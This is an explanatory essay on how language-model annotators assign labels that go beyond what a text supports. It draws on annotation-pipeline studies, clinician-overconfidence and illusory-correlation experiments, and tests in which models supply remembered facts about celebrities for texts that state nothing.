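# Auditing Inferential Overreach When Language Models Annotate Training Data

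## What it means for a label to go beyond the text

Text annotation means labelling pieces of writing according to written instructions. A label might be the topic of a news story, or a yes or no for whether a forum post is hostile towards immigrants. Social scientists count these labels, and developers train other models on them. Trained coders and paid crowd workers used to do this work, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do much of it. A language model used this way is called an annotator model.

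Annotators of every kind sometimes record more than a text establishes. For example, an annotator might label a writer "depressed" when the writer said only that they were tired. In the finished dataset, that label looks the same as one that the text supports, and a model trained on the dataset treats the two alike. The usual quality checks test whether labels are correct or whether annotators agree, and a label can pass both without any support in the text.

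### From codebook to student model

Annotation starts from a codebook, the written definitions and rules for applying each label. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook for tutoring strategies that gives each label an explanation, examples, non-examples, and borderline cases that just qualify or just miss. Two experts met weekly for six months to revise it. In another project that He and colleagues describe, three experts spent three months on a codebook, which a language model then applied to 3.3 million paragraphs of Chinese government policy.

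The codebook next becomes a prompt, the instructions the model receives along with each text. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for this step. The software writes one prompt for each question the coders want answered and fills in the definitions, examples and permitted answers. If the codebook has a "No label" option, the prompt includes instructions for using it. Users run the prompt over their data, review the results, correct the prompt and export the labels. Abstention means choosing "no label", "cannot determine" or an equivalent instead of a substantive label. An annotator without that option has to give every text a substantive label, even a silent text, which is one that contains no evidence on the attribute in question.

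In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) carried out the full process, from annotation to classifier training, on German TikTok comments. Their guidelines for crowd workers essentially consisted of two yes-or-no questions: does the comment refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively? They used the same guidelines, word for word, to prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which labelled 25,974 comments. They then trained small classifiers on the results. Models like these, which learn from an annotator model's labels, are called student models. The students received each comment and its final label, but no information about how GPT-5.2 had arrived at that label.

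Developers of language models use the same arrangement on a far larger scale to sort their training data. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model label 104.6 million web pages by attributes such as subject, page type and quality. The company trained a half-billion-parameter student model on a sample of those labels, then used it to label 23.6 billion pages at 50 times the speed. To save computing, it left the labelling instructions out of the student's training examples. In *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model labels 14 million documents and a half-billion-parameter model learns from those labels, but the pipeline adds a third model, a 73-million-parameter classifier, for fast scoring.

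Developers use language models as annotators mostly to save money. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2's 25,974 labels and $416 for crowd workers to label 5,000 comments. For three of the four base models they tried, the version trained on GPT-5.2's labels also beat the version trained on the crowd's, helped by having more than six times as many labels. The saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost per example at no more than $0.0025 for a self-hosted model and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to the £0.41 that three crowd judgments cost. Developers also have other motives, such as sparing people hours of reading abuse.

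In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) identify four assumptions behind the practice: models can stand in for human judgment, they are capable evaluators, they scale, and they are cheap. The prices above support the last assumption, at least for a single project. They object that researchers mostly test the first by correlating model labels with human ones, even though the human labels may themselves be poor measurements.

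### Grounded, inferred and unsupported labels

A label is grounded when an identifiable passage of the text states or clearly implies it. It is inferred when it requires an assumption about the person or situation that goes beyond the text. It is unsupported when the text offers no evidence for it, even if it is true. Inferential overreach means recording an inferred or unsupported label as if it were grounded. An annotator who guesses and records the label as a guess has not overreached.

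Labels from professionals also fall into all three groups. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 242,729 diagnoses from hospital emergency visits with each patient's record as it stood at admission. A specific finding, such as a laboratory result or an imaging report, directly supported 32.7% of the diagnoses. Another 37.0% had only indirect support, such as a home medication that suggests the condition. The remaining 30.4% had no basis in the record at that point, often because the decisive test came back later. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because a language model sorted the diagnoses, but four clinicians re-audited its work, and the ranking of the systems under test held up under their stricter standard.

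Many of those unsupported diagnoses were presumably right, because the doctors had information that the admission record lacks. But a student model that has to reproduce them from the admission record alone can only learn to guess.

### True labels without support

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) use the term "evidential validity" for whether the text supports a label, as distinct from whether the label is true. The two are independent, so there are four possible cases. The table below shows them for the label "nurse", varying only the text and the facts about Dana, an invented woman.

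| | True of the person | Not true of the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text** | Text: "Dana works as a nurse." Dana is a nurse. | Text: "Dana works as a nurse." Dana is a plumber, and the writer got it wrong. |
| **Not supported by the text** | Text: "Dana grows tomatoes." Dana is a nurse. | Text: "Dana grows tomatoes." Dana is a plumber. |

If a codebook calls for labels of what the text states, both labels in the top row are valid. The top right label accurately records a false statement, and anyone who studies what people write will want to keep it. The bottom left label is more awkward because it is true but goes beyond the text. For example, when Wang and Song gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the sentence "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", it labelled her occupation as entertainment, which is true of the singer but not supported by the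 sentence.

Checking the labels against an encyclopedia separates true labels from false ones, but it doesn't show whether the text supports them, so both cells on the left of the table pass. In the experiment on famous names from which the table comes, 354 of the 359 unsupported labels that Luna assigned (98.6%) matched the celebrity's entry in the public database Wikidata, so a fact-checker would have accepted nearly all of them. Human reviewers may do no better, because a reviewer who recognises the name brings the same outside knowledge. Random spot checks help little, since they seldom turn up a sparse text about a famous person.

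A true label that goes beyond the text causes little problem in a directory of facts about people. It is a problem when the variable is meant to describe the text, because the label then measures something else, and does so selectively. Among texts that did not state an occupation, Luna supplied the remembered one in 17% of those with a famous name and in none of those with an invented name. Chehbouni and colleagues use the standard distinction in measurement theory between random error, which makes a measurement unreliable, so that repeating it gives scattered results, and systematic error, which makes it invalid. An annotator that supplies the singer's occupation every time is perfectly reliable, so running it again will not expose the error.

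Labels for inner states can also go beyond the text. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supportive message shows that someone offered support, but not whether the recipient felt supported. Messages sent late at night show that the sender was active then, but not necessarily that their sleep was disturbed. Even when a model's prediction matches the person's later answers on a questionnaire, the match does not show that the messages contained enough evidence for the prediction.

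### The choir post

An invented post reads, "I've stopped going to choir. Can't be bothered lately." An annotator could plausibly give it four labels, each a little further from the text than the last.

"Stopped attending choir" is grounded because the first sentence states it. The only assumption is that the author is sincere, which nearly all reading requires.

The label "low motivation" is based on the second sentence, and whether it is grounded depends on the codebook. If the codebook defines low motivation as a reported unwillingness to make an effort, the label is grounded. If it defines low motivation as a condition that affects most of a person's life, the annotator has to assume that the author cannot be bothered with other things either. The post doesn't establish this, and the unwillingness could have a specific cause, such as a new conductor.

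"Depressed" is an inferred label that rests on several assumptions. *Toward psychiatry as a 'human' science of mind* lists the criteria in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual: five of nine symptoms nearly every day for at least two weeks, including depressed mood or diminished interest or pleasure. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires five of ten symptoms. According to Mario Maj, in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, it also requires significant functional impairment and excludes cases better explained by another illness, a medication or bereavement. The choir post contains at most one symptom, diminished interest, and even that is doubtful because ICD-11 refers to interest in "activities" and the author names only one. The post doesn't mention sleep, appetite, concentration or guilt. An annotator who uses "depressed" only in the everyday sense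 of feeling low still has to assume that low mood, rather than night shifts or boredom, keeps the author at home.

"At risk of self-harm" adds the assumption that this author's supposed depression is of a kind that brings such a risk. Suicidal thoughts are one of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, and a person can meet the criteria without them. *ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025) describes a collection of 1,484 Reddit posts in which a psychologist marked depressed mood 328 times and suicidal thoughts in 165 posts. The choir post doesn't mention harm, death or despair, so the label is unsupported. The post could count as weak evidence of risk only if the author is depressed, which is itself an assumption, and a codebook that accepted this reasoning would have to accept it for almost any complaint of tiredness. A crisis service may still want a person to look at the post because missing a case can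 do so much harm, and "needs a second look" would be an honest label for that purpose.

The sequence is persuasive because each label seems only a small step from the one before, but the chance of error accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three later labels is true of 60% of the authors for whom the previous label is true. The last label would then be true of about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of the authors for whom the first is true. With real figures, the share would still shrink at every step that is less than certain.

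### Misreading, and inference that the codebook permits

A label overreaches when the annotator reads the text correctly but then infers more than it says. This differs from a misreading, such as labeling "I nearly stopped going to choir" as "stopped attending choir", which anyone who compares the label with the text will see. Comparing the two helps less with overreach, because the reviewer may find the extra inference just as natural as the annotator did.

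Some inferences beyond the text are legitimate because the codebook allows them. Li, Barata and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition*, train a model to decide whether a sentence shows a given symptom of depression. The model gets a short definition of the symptom and instructions to ignore symptoms that the writer denies or mentions only as past. A positive label requires no evidence of duration, severity or impairment, and the model makes no diagnosis. One sentence in their data, about sleep troubles and a reliance on sleeping pills, is labeled "sleep issues: present", with the written rationale that this may indicate sleep disturbance. The word "may" shows that the label involves some inference, but the codebook allows that inference, so it is not overreach. It would become overreach if someone later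 renamed the column "depressed" and used it to train a classifier of patients.

Where a codebook draws this line has a large effect on the labels. Bao and colleagues began with posts that an earlier project had flagged using a broader depression questionnaire. Their psychologist, who worked from the stricter DSM-5 definitions and wrote a rationale for each decision, found no symptom in 392 of the 1,484 posts, about a quarter. When a codebook leaves the line vague, annotators draw their own. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) profiles two people who annotated the same dataset. Neither misreads the text, but the first chooses "neutral" whenever a label would need inference beyond direct textual support, while the second accepts a plausible, direct inference.

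### Why literal wording is not enough

A rule that allowed annotators to label only what a text states outright would fail on a good deal of ordinary language. "I know which bus your daughter takes" can be a threat, though it contains no threatening word. "Thirty days today, and my sponsor baked me a cake" never mentions addiction, but most readers will understand that the author is recovering from one.

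Sarcasm is worse, because the literal wording can mislead. One comment in Hakimi and colleagues' data reads, in translation, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by *Leitkultur*, a charged German term for a dominant culture to which immigrants should adapt, and an emoji that signals sarcasm. The writer may be mocking the demand for assimilation, which would make the comment harmless, or mocking tolerance, which would make it hostile. An annotator who sticks to the literal words misses this ambiguity, while one who infers has to pick a target for the sarcasm with little evidence from the comment. Abstaining seems right here, but an annotator has to notice the sarcasm to know to abstain.

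In Li and colleagues' emergency-department data, only 43% of the diagnoses that the admission record fully supported appeared there word for word. The other 57% had to be inferred from findings, so a literal rule would exclude them. Language models without special training recovered between 37% and 65% of the verbatim diagnoses and between 3% and 31% of the rest. Models can therefore infer too little as well as too much, at least when the task is to produce diagnoses from a medical record.

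These cases differ from "depressed" in the choir example in the kind of knowledge the reader adds. Knowing what a sponsor is, or what a laboratory value indicates, is general knowledge that helps someone read the text, whereas supposing that the choir member also sleeps badly is a guess about one particular person. A rough test is whether a reader who accepts every word of the text could sensibly deny the label. It is hard to deny that the author with the cake is in recovery but easy to deny that the addiction was to alcohol, so "in recovery" is grounded and "alcoholic" is inferred. The test leaves some cases open, including *Leitkultur*.

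### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Confidence is the probability that an annotator attaches to its own label. The annotator can write this number out, or researchers can compute it from the model's internal probabilities. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of labels that are correct. If an annotator is well calibrated, nine in ten of the labels it gives at 90% confidence are correct. But "correct" can mean either that the label is true or that the text supports it. An annotator could have good reason to be 97% sure that Dana is a nurse, even if the text is about tomatoes and gives the label no support.

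Precision and recall compare an annotator's labels with reference labels, which usually come from trained people. Precision is the share of the annotator's labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the annotator finds. In the study by Hakimi and colleagues, crowd workers confirmed 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile, so its precision against the crowd was 0.61. Overreach tends to lower precision, and abstaining too readily lowers recall. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites an observation by Pangakis and Wolken that language models tend towards high recall and low precision as annotators. Overreach would produce this pattern, but so would a loosely worded codebook.

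Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would give. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to relabel 120 comments, the expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, but kappa was 0.73. Most comments were harmless, and the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57%.

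All of these scores except confidence depend on the quality of the reference labels. In Yuan and colleagues' project, two trained coders gave the same answer on 34.8% of messages when they judged how intimate a disclosure was. A prompt tuned to the first coder's labels then scored 75.2% against that coder and 41.0% against the second. The reference labels may also come from models. Essential AI reports a kappa of 0.74 for its large annotator model, measured against labels from two other language models. The formulas also don't take the text into account, so if the reference coder and the model both wrongly mark the choir post "depressed", the shared mistake counts as agreement and raises precision and recall.

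## What experiments on clinicians found about confident inference

Clinicians, like an annotator reading the choir post, often have to judge what a person is like from little material. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how accurate such judgments are and how well the judges' confidence matches their accuracy. The experiments show how trained people come to overreach, and some of the causes could plausibly operate in language models too. They can't show how often a model overreaches, because all the judges were human.

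### One case in four instalments

In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965, reprinted in a 1982 collection), Stuart Oskamp tested whether psychologists are right to feel surer about a person as they learn more about them. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates read about a real man, given the name Joseph Kidd, in four instalments. The first gave little more than his age and occupation, and the next three covered his childhood, his years at school and college, and his life since then. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's habits and attitudes, such as how he felt about his mother, and stated their confidence in each answer. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20% on average.

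| Instalments read | Correct answers | Average confidence | Answers changed since the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26.0% | 33.2% | – |
| Two | 23.0% | 39.2% | 13.2 of 25 |
| Three | 28.4% | 46.0% | 11.4 of 25 |
| Four | 27.8% | 52.8% | 8.1 of 25 |

Between the first stage and the last, average confidence rose by almost 20 percentage points, while accuracy rose by less than two points, equivalent to less than half a question. By the end, the average judge expected to have about 13 answers right but had only seven right.

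The judges also changed fewer answers at each stage. Oskamp took this as a sign that they had formed an impression of Kidd early and were reluctant to revise it. Part of the decline may have a more charitable explanation, since people who have already read a good deal should expect each new page to change their answers less. But that would justify keeping the earlier answers only if they were good, and they were barely better than guesses.

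Oskamp cautioned against generalising from these results. The experiment used one case and one test, only a quarter of the judges were practising clinicians, and the questions may have been harder than the ones clinicians usually face. The 25-point gap at the last stage is therefore a poor estimate of how overconfident clinicians are in general. The experiment does show that reading more can raise confidence without raising accuracy, even when the added material is all true and about the right person.

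Oskamp scored whether the answers were true of Kidd, not whether the text supported them. Still, accuracy so close to chance suggests that the instalments contained little evidence, or at least little the judges could use, for most of the answers. The test did not include "cannot determine" as an option, though it would often have been the right response.

### Links that the data did not contain

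Oskamp's judges were overconfident about one man. Loren and Jean Chapman studied a more general error, in which clinicians believe that a sign indicates a trait when it does not.

The Chapmans began with the Draw-A-Person test, in which a patient draws a person and a psychologist interprets the drawing. The test was very popular, although Schaeffer's *Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test* (1964) noted that studies of specific claims about it had typically come out negative. In 1967 the Chapmans asked clinicians which features of a drawing go with which symptoms and traits. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91% said unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. Earlier research had disconfirmed these links, but anyone who measured only agreement would have concluded that the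 clinicians' judgements were sound.

The Chapmans then showed drawings to undergraduates who did not know the test. Each drawing came with statements about the person who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about his manliness. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings went with any symptom. The undergraduates still reported that unusual eyes went with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with worries about manliness, much as the clinicians had. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation, a link that observers report between things that are unrelated or less closely related than the observers think.

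The effect was just as large when the undergraduates went through the drawings on three successive days, or when they could look at each one for as long as they liked.

In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the experiment with the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. They asked clinicians about signs of homosexuality, which the American diagnostic manual then classed as a disorder. Most clinicians named responses such as mentions of feminine clothing or genitals. Undergraduates reported the same signs after reading materials in which those signs had no correlation with homosexuality. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982) suggested that these tests may be projective in a second sense, because clinicians may project their own preconceptions into their descriptions of patients.

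These experiments don't prove that clinicians acquired their beliefs the way the undergraduates did, because clinicians could have learned them from the test's manuals, which contained the same links. But the undergraduates formed the beliefs without having read any manuals or treated any patients, so neither is necessary.

Dowling and Graham (1976) extended the work to a more objective test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire whose scales have names such as Depression. They paired the scale names with ten statements about behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible", so that each statement appeared equally often with every scale. Undergraduates still reported a link for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine. Watts and colleagues infer that the error does not necessarily shrink with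 clinical experience. That seems fair if it means only that experience may not reduce the error, because one course provides much less experience than a clinical career, and the number of statistically significant results also depends on group size.

### How judges agree without evidence

The undergraduates and the clinicians could agree because they shared the same word associations. Both ordinary speech and psychology link eyes with watching, and watching with suspicion. If two judges both answer from that association, they will give the same answer without consulting each other or using any evidence from the drawing.

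King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, measured this effect in graphology, the practice of reading personality from handwriting. They randomly paired 40 handwritten copies of the same cooking recipe with invented personality profiles. After 15 minutes with the collection, 78 undergraduates judged how strongly each handwriting feature went with each trait. The students reported links that graphologists claim, such as one between upward-sloping lines and optimism, even though the pairings were random.

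A separate group, who knew nothing about the handwriting task, rated how similar pairs of words such as "ascending" and "optimistic" were in meaning. These ratings explained 47% of the variation in the main group's average judgments, while the real correlations in the collection explained almost none. King and Koehler also prepared two versions of the collection, with every personality score in one reversed in the other. Judges who relied on the data should have given opposite answers for the two versions, or reported no link in either, but the average judgments from the two versions correlated at 0.83.

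King and Koehler raise an objection to their own result. Each participant had to make 84 judgments, and someone who saw no links might have felt odd answering "unrelated" every time and relied on the meanings of the words to have something to report. So in another experiment, with 58 undergraduates, King and Koehler included some nearly perfect correlations for participants to find. Half of these matched the meanings of the words and half ran against them. Participants usually got the direction right, but they reported the correlations that ran against word meaning as much weaker. For writing speed, they got even the direction wrong, reporting that fast writing went with impulsiveness when the fast writers in the collection were almost always cautious.

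Word association can therefore override evidence as well as fill gaps in it. However, people noticed most of the strong correlations, even when these went against the word associations.

King and Koehler review a case similar to the choir post, a 1991 study by James and Loewenthal in which untrained judges consistently took untidy handwriting as a sign of depression, though it did not predict depression. They also cite a review in which graphologists' interpretations correlated with each other at 0.42 and those of untrained people at 0.30, so training added a little to the agreement that already came from the language.

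Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so agreement that comes from a shared assumption still raises the score and looks like reliability.

Assumptions about which traits go together cause a related problem. Berman and Kenny (1976), in *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, had people rate others on several traits and found that these assumptions biased the ratings. The bias was about the same size whether the raters answered at once or later, and whatever the true correlation between the traits. In many annotation projects, the annotator fills in several columns for each text. If the annotator assumes that low motivation and depression go together, a mark in one column makes a mark in the other more likely, and an analyst may later find a correlation that came from the annotator's assumption.

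### Confidence that follows the story

Shared associations explain why judges settle on the same wrong answer, but not why they feel sure of it. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argue that people predict whichever outcome most resembles the description they are given, and that their confidence depends on how good the resemblance is. People give too little weight to how common the outcome is or how reliable the description is.

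In one of their experiments, 114 graduate students in psychology read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and rather mechanical young man with little sympathy for others, and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. More than 95% put computer science above humanities and education, although another group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with a third group's rankings of how much Tom resembled the typical student in each field. The sketch supposedly came from projective tests like the Chapmans', and the psychology students relied on it even though they estimated that predictions based on such tests would be right only 23% of the time.

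In a similar experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that people like them were right about 55% of the time on the task, and told another group 27%. The second group reported lower confidence on average, 56% compared with 70%, but this was still twice the success rate they had been told. The lower figure did not bring their predictions closer to the true frequencies of the fields.

The description of "Dick" comes closest to a text with no bearing on the question asked. Participants learned that Dick came from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, with 70 engineers in one version and 30 in the other. They read that he was 30, married, able, motivated and well liked, none of which indicated his profession. The typical estimate of the chance that he was an engineer was 50% in both versions. For a man with no description at all, the same participants answered 70% or 30%, so they knew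 how to use the group proportions but set them aside when given a worthless description.

This result applies only partly to annotation. Someone betting on Dick's profession should rely on the 70% or 30%, but an annotator recording what the text says should not, because "engineer" would be an unsupported label even if 99 of the 100 men were engineers. The participants' 50% may even have been the nearest they could get to "I can't tell". The result is still relevant to annotation because it shows that a text can affect a judgment even when it contains nothing relevant to it.

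Kahneman and Tversky also found that people trust evidence more when its parts fit together. They predict a B average more confidently from two Bs than from an A and a C. Up to a point this is reasonable, but consistent pieces of evidence are often consistent because they repeat each other. Suppose that two tests each correlate *r* with an outcome and *ρ* with each other. The best combination of the two then correlates with the outcome at

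*R* = *r* √(2 / (1 + *ρ*))

If *r* is 0.4 and the two tests are uncorrelated, *R* is about 0.57. If the tests correlate at 0.8, *R* is only about 0.42, so the second test adds almost nothing. Kahneman and Tversky gave people scores from both kinds of pair and explained that all the tests predicted college performance equally well. The participants were more confident with the correlated pair, even though it predicts performance less accurately. Kahneman and Tversky call such unwarranted confidence the "illusion of validity" and note that it often persists in people who know about it.

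An annotator could make the same mistake with the choir post. "I've stopped going to choir" and "Can't be bothered lately" probably describe a single fact, a loss of interest in choir, so they should count as little more than one piece of evidence, even though they fit together well and resemble a familiar picture of depression. A post that also mentioned poor sleep and an exciting new job would be less coherent but contain more information.

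In *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, Ruscio (2000) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when the predictions were fairly good. Undergraduates used scores on personality scales to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was, and for each man they gave a range that they were 75% sure contained the true score. The median participant's ranges contained the true score 38% of the time, and no participant's did so more than 62% of the time. Setting a range is an unfamiliar task, which may account for some of this shortfall, but it does not explain why a participant's narrower ranges were no more accurate than the wider ones.

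Ruscio also varied the information participants received. Those who saw only scales with a reasonably strong link to antisocial behaviour made predictions that correlated with the true scores at 0.42 on average. Others also received some weak scales and were clearly told that they were weak, and their average was 0.34. The extra scales did harm because some participants gave them as much weight as the strong ones, whereas extra material in Oskamp's experiment had only failed to help.

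### Evidence that confidence does track accuracy

Across a wider set of studies, clinicians' confidence is weakly but positively related to their accuracy. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians. The studies date from 1970 to 2011, so they don't include Oskamp's earlier experiment. Confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. Miller and colleagues conclude that confidence matches accuracy better than most scholars had assumed.

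If clinicians were right half the time and confident half the time, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that they were right in 57.5% of their confident judgments and 42.5% of the others. Someone with time to recheck half the cases should start with the less confident ones, but many of the confident ones would be wrong too. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because Miller and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results.

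The correlation does not show whether clinicians' overall level of confidence is right. If every clinician added 30 points to every confidence rating, the ratings would be badly calibrated, but the correlation would stay the same. Oskamp's finding about the level of confidence is therefore compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding.

The link between confidence and accuracy also varied a good deal across the 36 studies. It was stronger when the condition they were assessing was common and when clinicians worked from written materials, which is encouraging for text annotation. It was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, as Oskamp's judges did.

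More recent studies of medical and dental diagnosis tend to find a stronger relationship between confidence and accuracy, though with exceptions. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* (2025), clinicians who felt mildly or very confident about a skin lesion were right more often than participants as a whole, by four to seven percentage points depending on the set of images. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) shows that an average correlation can hide cases that most people get wrong while remaining fairly confident. About 70% of participants got one of the seven cases right, and their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. Only 35% got another one right, but average confidence was still 6.3.

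The evidence on experience is mixed. Oskamp cites two early studies, one of them his own, in which experienced psychologists were less confident than novices. Their lower confidence was probably more appropriate, since many studies had found professionals no more accurate than untrained people at judging personality. In *Periodontal precision* (2025), a study of the diagnosis of gum disease, confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.37 among specialists and 0.16 among undergraduates, so specialists seem to have had a better sense of when they were right. But *Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare*, a review of 77 articles, found poor calibration at every level of experience. Experience probably helps most where clinicians soon learn whether they were right, and a psychologist who reads suspiciousness into a drawing may never learn that.

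Newer experiments have revisited Oskamp's design. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, had 86 undergraduates diagnose invented patients whose symptoms appeared in three stages. One group had no preparation, one studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and one kept the sheet throughout. Across all participants, the excess of confidence over accuracy grew from 15 points at the first stage to 21 at the last. Oskamp would have predicted an increase, but this one was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not confirm his result.

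The differences between the groups were much clearer. Overconfidence was 26 to 37 points among participants who had studied the sheet for five minutes, 12 to 23 among the unprepared, and never more than 8 among those who kept the sheet. Part of the five-minute group's overconfidence came from worse answers, since it was about nine points less accurate than the others. But in a follow-up experiment, accuracy was similar in all three groups and the five-minute group was still the most overconfident. When Hong and colleagues let participants ask for more symptoms, that group did so at the first opportunity in 42% of cases, compared with 60% for each of the other groups. Studying the sheet briefly seems to have made people more willing to commit to an answer.

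New information can also justify the confidence it adds. In *Plasma biomarkers increase diagnostic confidence in patients with Alzheimer's disease* (2024), clinicians diagnosed dementia patients from their clinical reports, then received blood test results. Among the 120 patients whose diagnosis stayed the same, average confidence rose from 78% to 83%. Confidence rose for 91 of these patients, and 74 of their diagnoses (81%) matched the final one. The blood tests measured something closely tied to the disease, whereas an account of Kidd's schooldays was only loosely related to his feelings about his mother. More text should raise an annotator's confidence in a label only if it is relevant to that label.

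### Which mechanisms could carry over to language models

Word association is the strongest candidate. A language model learns by predicting words from the words around them, so it learns which words tend to appear together, including in stereotypes and in the manuals of discredited tests. If people often write about wide eyes and suspicion together, a model can learn the link without any evidence that it holds for real people. Models trained on similar text could also learn the same links, and their agreement would then be as uninformative as that of the Chapmans' clinicians. An illusory correlation is a false generalisation, unlike the fact about Sheryl Crow that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied in Wang and Song's experiment, which happened to be true.

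The effect of story coherence could plausibly carry over to models as well. A text in which every detail fits the usual picture of depression will resemble the training texts about depression, so a model may give the label a high probability even if the details all repeat one fact. But resemblance is sometimes good evidence, and a model with enough data might learn to discount repetition better than people do. The human experiments can't settle this. A direct test would give a model two texts that support a label equally well and check whether it is more confident about the one with the tidier story.

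The cause of reluctance to withhold judgment is harder to identify. King and Koehler worried that their participants felt obliged to find something, and that pressure came from the task as much as from the people. An annotation prompt can create the same pressure, most obviously if it offers no way to abstain. Even with a "cannot determine" option, a model might not use it because its training rewarded answers over admissions of ignorance. This would look like human reluctance but have a different cause, and it might need a different remedy. Remedies for people have had only mixed success. Ruscio, for example, told some participants they would have to justify their predictions to their peers, which improved their confidence ranges only when all the information was strong.

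Other findings about clinicians apply to annotator models only by analogy. Oskamp's judges may have kept their early answers because they had committed to them, but an annotator model usually receives the whole text at once and has no earlier answer to stick to, unless the software feeds its previous labels back to it. Watts and colleagues explain illusory correlation partly by memory, since people remember the suspicious patient who drew strange eyes and forget the trusting one who did the same. A model with fixed weights does not build up memories of the texts it labels, although its training data may contain other people's selective memories. Hong and colleagues found that having the sheet on the desk helped undergraduates with five minutes' preparation, which is weak evidence that keeping the codebook in the prompt would help a model trained on whole medical textbooks.

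Oskamp's 25-point gap and the correlation of 0.15 are not estimates for any annotator model. Clinicians report confidence by putting a number on a feeling, while a model's confidence may be a figure it writes out or a probability that researchers read from its internals, and those two measures can differ. Models are easier to experiment on in one respect, because researchers can give a model the same text again with one sentence removed and no memory of the first reading. A clinician who has read about Kidd's childhood can't be made to forget it.

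## Experiments that change the text, the names or the instructions

A researcher who finds the label "depressed" in a dataset of real posts can rarely prove that it overreaches, because people disagree about what a post implies. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing the texts themselves, so they know which labels the texts support. If a text mentions only gardening, for example, the valid label for occupation is "cannot determine". The experimenter then changes one thing, such as the person's name or a sentence in the prompt, and compares the labels. Everything else is identical, so a consistent difference must come from the change.

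The method can also test whether a model follows its codebook. If a definition changes and the text stays the same, a model that follows the codebook should change its labels only where the new definition requires it.

### Famous names in conflicting and silent texts

Wang and Song, whose experiment produced the Sheryl Crow example, applied this method to celebrities. They started with a list of the 1,000 people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages in the year to October 2026 and dropped five entries that were not individual people. For each of the remaining 995, they prepared up to four control names. One shared the celebrity's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated invented name that suggested the same region and gender.

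Wang and Song put each name into the same short texts. Some texts conflicted with the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, or more subtly by giving a birth year and mentioning leaking pipes. Others gave no relevant details, such as one in which the person had joined a community choir and nothing indicated their age, job or country. They told the models to use only what the text states or clearly implies, and to choose "cannot determine" otherwise. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with 121,594 different prompts for each.

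The control names matter because a model might lean towards "entertainment" for anyone who sings in a choir, whatever their name. Subtracting the result for an invented name leaves the effect of the model's prior information about the celebrity. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, Wang and Song explored the results for 300 celebrities, fixed ten predictions for each model, and then tested them on the other 695. Twenty-nine of the 30 predictions held up.

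The models recognised between 93% and 99% of the celebrities, so they had outside knowledge to draw on. When the text contradicted that knowledge, no model ever gave the remembered label. Claude got about 6% of occupations wrong in the subtler conflicting texts, but its mistakes never matched the celebrity's real occupation.

On the silent texts, however, Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often with a celebrity's name than with an invented one, the remembered age bracket 14.9 points more often, and the remembered country 6.8 points more often. It never supplied these labels for the invented names. Claude and Gemini answered "cannot determine" every time on these three attributes.

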